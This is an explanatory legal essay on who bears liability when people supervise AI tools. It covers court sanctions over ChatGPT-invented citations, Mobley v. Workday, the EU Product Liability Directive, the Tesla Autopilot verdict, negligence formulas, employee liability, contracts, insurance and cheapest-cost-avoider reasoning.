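Courts have also held senior lawyers responsible. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow, removed them from the case and referred them to their regulators. Only one had taken citations from ChatGPT. Another had drafted the documents, and the third, who led the practice group, had let them be filed under his name without checking them. The judge did not punish the firm, finding that it had made reasonable efforts to prevent this.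 The High Court in London warned in *Ayinde* (2025) that in future cases it would ask whether the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical measures to stop such errors.

Invented citations are an easy case for the courts because any lawyer can look up a decision in a few minutes. A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan often has no similar way to check it. Malpractice law generally asks whether the doctor gave the care a competent doctor would have given in the circumstances. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this standard to AI advice in the United States in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A doctor who harms a patient by following AI advice to depart from standard care risks liability, while one who rejects that advice and gives standard care is generally safe, even if the AI was right. They concluded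 that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. This could change if following a well-tested tool becomes part of standard care.

Jurors may be more likely to blame a professional who rejects a correct AI output than one who accepts a wrong one. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. A short written case is a poor substitute for a trial, but radiologists who expect this reaction have a reason to accept doubtful flags, and patients would then get more false alarms.

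No court has yet given a leading decision on whether a doctor is negligent for relying on a modern AI tool that turns out to be wrong. English courts would ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, which is hard to answer while doctors have no settled practice for using these tools.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

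As Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent*, American discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents, and Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but in July 2024 let part of the second go ahead. His claims of deliberate discrimination failed. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

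Lin reasoned that, on Mobley's account, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some applicants and rejected others. By contrast, she reasoned, if an employer used a spreadsheet program to filter out everyone over forty, the program's maker would not be the employer's agent. In May 2025 she provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

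In one of the latest rulings, on 22 June 2026, Lin also let claims under California's own discrimination law proceed, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, following a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes such an agent directly liable for its own part in the hiring process.

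Three weeks earlier, a magistrate judge had made the case harder to prove. She refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also found that Workday did not control its customers' records of applicants. Some third parties, when asked for information, had told the applicants' lawyers to get it from Workday.

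These rulings are about whether the claims may continue. No court has decided that Workday's tools discriminated, or that the company was in fact anyone's agent. The outcome could also depend on where an applicant sues. According to HR Dive, Workday cites decisions by the Seventh and Eleventh Circuit federal appeals courts that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. The California district court in which Mobley sued reached the opposite conclusion in 2017.

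Harder cases may depend on what the human reviewer does. Some of Workday's newer features only score applicants for a recruiter to consider. Chang argues that the provider is an agent if recruiters could reject the recommendations but almost never do, and is not an agent if they treat the recommendations as one piece of information among several. Chang's reason is that a recommendation recruiters almost never reject has the same weight as an automatic rejection. This is an argument about what courts should do, and Lin has not yet ruled on it. If courts accept it, a provider's liability will depend partly on how much time its customers give their recruiters to review applicants.

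Chang contrasts Mobley's case with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information about a radio host, and the journalist realised it was false within about an hour and a half. Chang thinks the journalist kept the power to decide, while an employer that lets software reject people has handed that power to the software.

### The European Union's new product rules

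European Union law gives some injured people a simpler claim against the provider. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly treats software as a product. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date from 9 December. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, whose application to software was disputed.

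A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it keeps learning after its release. A claimant could argue that a tired reviewer clicking "approve" is a foreseeable use, though no court has ruled on that. Several other provisions matter for AI tools:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible.
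- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer disproves it.
- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its later software updates introduce.
- A company that develops a tool for its own use counts as a manufacturer. So does one that substantially modifies someone else's tool and then puts it into service.

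Under the provision most important for human supervision, a manufacturer whose defective product causes damage owes the injured person full compensation even if a third party's mistake contributed. If a defective AI tool and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient can recover the whole loss from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. The manufacturer owes the patient less only if the patient, or someone for whom the patient is responsible, was also at fault.

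However, the directive covers a narrow range of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. A company that pays a wrong invoice cannot claim under it, nor can an applicant whose only loss is a missed interview.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who still had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each member state's law.

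### Dividing fault between a driver and Tesla

A Florida jury has divided responsibility between a driver who was supposed to be supervising an automated system and the company that made it. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through a junction at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

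The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sent the case to trial, describes both sides' failures in detail. McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45-mile-an-hour limit. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

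But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, and had not braked or sounded a warning. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was meant for highways, but drivers could use it on country roads like this one. McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

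Tesla argued that the driver was the only cause. Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially. There was evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent, and that McGee would probably have paid more attention if Tesla had reduced that danger. She also found that the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to pay attention without saying what could happen if they didn't. Many AI tools give users a similar instruction to check important information.

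In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a news report on the case, lists the award as $19.47 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's share of the losses, which the jury put at $129 million. Fortune (2025) reports that McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant.

Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Under the EU's new directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims the full $129 million and would have to recover the driver's share from him. The difference is large for victims when the person supervising has little money or insurance.

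Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation.

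The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash. The groups say that a manufacturer need not warn people about the obvious danger of looking away from the road, and that punishing a company for leaving out extra safeguards will discourage it from offering any. The victims' lawyers had pointed out that General Motors already restricted where drivers could use its comparable system, which weakens the claim that Tesla had no practical alternative. But their expert conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

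It probably mattered that the victims were bystanders, because someone standing beside a parked car has no chance to supervise anything. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the claim came from the driver's side, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

### Does having a reviewer protect the deployer?

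A real check is good evidence that the deployer took reasonable care. American courts sometimes test this with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm.

Suppose an accounting firm uses the invoice tool for a client, and its clerk costs €30 an hour. Checking all 10,000 invoices at a minute each costs €5,000 a month. If the clerk catches 120 errors that would each have cost the client €20, the check prevents €2,400 of harm, before subtracting any harm from correct codes the clerk changes by mistake. Under Hand's formula, the firm is not careless if it skips this check. But suppose 200 of the invoices are for more than €10,000, and the tool misreads two of those amounts a month,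 costing the client an average of €1,000 each. Checking those 200 costs €100 and prevents up to €2,000 of harm, so a firm that skipped that check would have trouble defending itself.

Courts rarely decide cases on numbers alone, and none has yet set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, but they can examine what the deployer knew. If a firm's time stamps show a clerk approving invoices too fast to read them, the client's lawyer can argue that the firm knew the invoices weren't being checked, much as Tesla knew about McGee's strikeouts. A firm that falsely told clients that a person checks every output may also face a claim for misrepresentation.

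Human review gives an employer weak protection under discrimination law, even when the review is genuine. Chang cites two US Supreme Court decisions. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the court held that one discriminatory step in a selection process can be unlawful even if the final results are balanced. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), it held that a manager's own judgment does not necessarily break the link between a colleague's bias and the decision. An employer may therefore still be liable when a recruiter honestly considers a biased score. The SCHUFA ruling creates a similar risk under European privacy law.

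If a company measures its reviewers' work, finds that a clerk catches only 40% of errors and changes nothing, it has created written evidence against itself. The ruling on Workday's bias tests suggests that a company could keep such results confidential by having lawyers run the tests. That may be sensible for the company, but it keeps the results from the people affected and possibly from the staff who could act on them. A better defence is to measure the reviewers' work, make a reasonable change and keep a record of both.

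### When the employee pays

An employee who carelessly harms someone is usually liable too, at least in common-law countries. Claimants seldom sue the employee, because the employer is liable for the same loss and has more money. In the western United States, however, individual supervisors are not liable under federal employment discrimination law. The Ninth Circuit held this in *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), partly out of concern for people with limited resources.

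Countries differ widely on whether the employer can then reclaim the money from the employee. In *Lister v. Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court held that a lorry driver who had injured a colleague had to reimburse his employer. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to use it except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. German courts scale the employee's share to the degree of fault, from nothing for a slight slip to potentially the full loss for gross negligence. California requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs.

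The invoice clerk is more likely to be disciplined than sued. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for a single missed error. In Britain, an employee with enough service can challenge the dismissal. A tribunal would then consider whether the employer had acted reasonably, and could take into account how many invoices the employer expected the clerk to check.

Deliberate wrongdoing is treated differently, and a clerk who knowingly approves a false invoice may have to repay the money and face prosecution. Criminal charges for carelessness are much rarer, though the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe was charged after a death. An employee who signs off on an AI tool's output can ask their employer to confirm in writing that it will cover claims against them and that its insurance includes this work.

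### Disclaimers, indemnities and insurance

If the tool reads €6,000 as €60,000, the clerk approves it and the company pays, the supplier normally has to return the extra €54,000. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the company will probably lose most of that money unless its contract with the tool's provider lets it claim for the loss.

Software contracts often make that difficult. The provider typically does not promise accurate output, requires the customer to check it, and limits its total liability to the fees of the previous twelve months. If the tool costs €2,000 a month, the company can recover at most €24,000, which leaves it €30,000 short. The provider can also argue that it owes nothing, because the contract required the customer to check the output and the clerk who approved the payment evidently did not do so properly.

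An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses, usually when an outsider makes a claim. In response to the objection that liability would cripple software companies, Chang notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its more than 10,000 customers. Whatever the courts decide, the provider and the employer can use an indemnity to divide the cost between themselves. This works best when both have lawyers and bargaining power. A small firm usually has to accept the provider's standard terms, although British and German courts can refuse to enforce some unreasonable ones even between businesses.

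Contract terms that limit a provider's liability bind only the parties to the contract. A rejected applicant never agreed to them, and the Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person.

Insurance may not cover losses for which the provider disclaims liability. Ordinary business liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a mistake that causes only financial loss usually needs professional liability cover. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A deployer that signs the provider's disclaimer and renews its insurance without reading the exclusions may bear the whole risk itself.

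### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That gives them a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent. The principle is a useful test of the rules and contracts that courts enforce, though courts do not apply it as a general rule.

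In the invoice example, the answer differs from one kind of error to another. Suppose the tool miscodes all of the company's 100 credit notes each month, and 500 other customers have the same problem on the same scale. The other figures are also invented, and each precaution except the last works perfectly:

| Error | Precaution | Cost in the first year | Errors prevented | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
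| Miscoded credit notes | Provider fixes the tool for all 501 customers | €50,000 | 601,200 | €0.08 |
| Miscoded credit notes | Deployer sends them to a trained clerk | €1,500 | 1,200 | €1.25 |
| Missing facts, such as the office move | Deployer connects the tool to its purchase orders | €3,000 | 240 | €12.50 |
| Misread large amounts | Clerk checks 200 large invoices a month | €1,200 | 24 | €50 |
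| All kinds | Clerk checks all 10,000 invoices and catches 60% | €60,000 | 1,440 | €42 |

The provider can prevent the credit-note errors most cheaply, because one repair serves every customer. Only the deployer can supply its own purchase orders. The clerk is best placed to catch a misread amount, but the deployer has to decide which invoices the clerk sees and allow time to check them. A contract that makes the customer responsible for every error gives the provider little financial reason to make the eight-cent repair, apart from the fear of losing customers.

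Who is liable under Calabresi's principle depends on how far back one looks. In the last five seconds before the Key Largo crash, McGee could have prevented it simply by looking up. Over the previous three months, Tesla could perhaps have prevented it by locking out a driver with 23 strikeouts. Similarly, the clerk looks like the person who could most easily stop a wrong payment if one considers only the moment of approval, but the manager usually does if one considers the month in which the company bought the tool and set the clerk's workload.

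The provider may not learn that the tool misreads credit notes until a deployer reports it, and a deployer that could pass on every loss would have less reason to look for errors or report them. Dividing the loss can therefore work better than placing all of it on one party. For example, the contract could make the deployer bear the cost of credit-note errors until it reports the fault, and the provider bear it from a fixed date afterwards.
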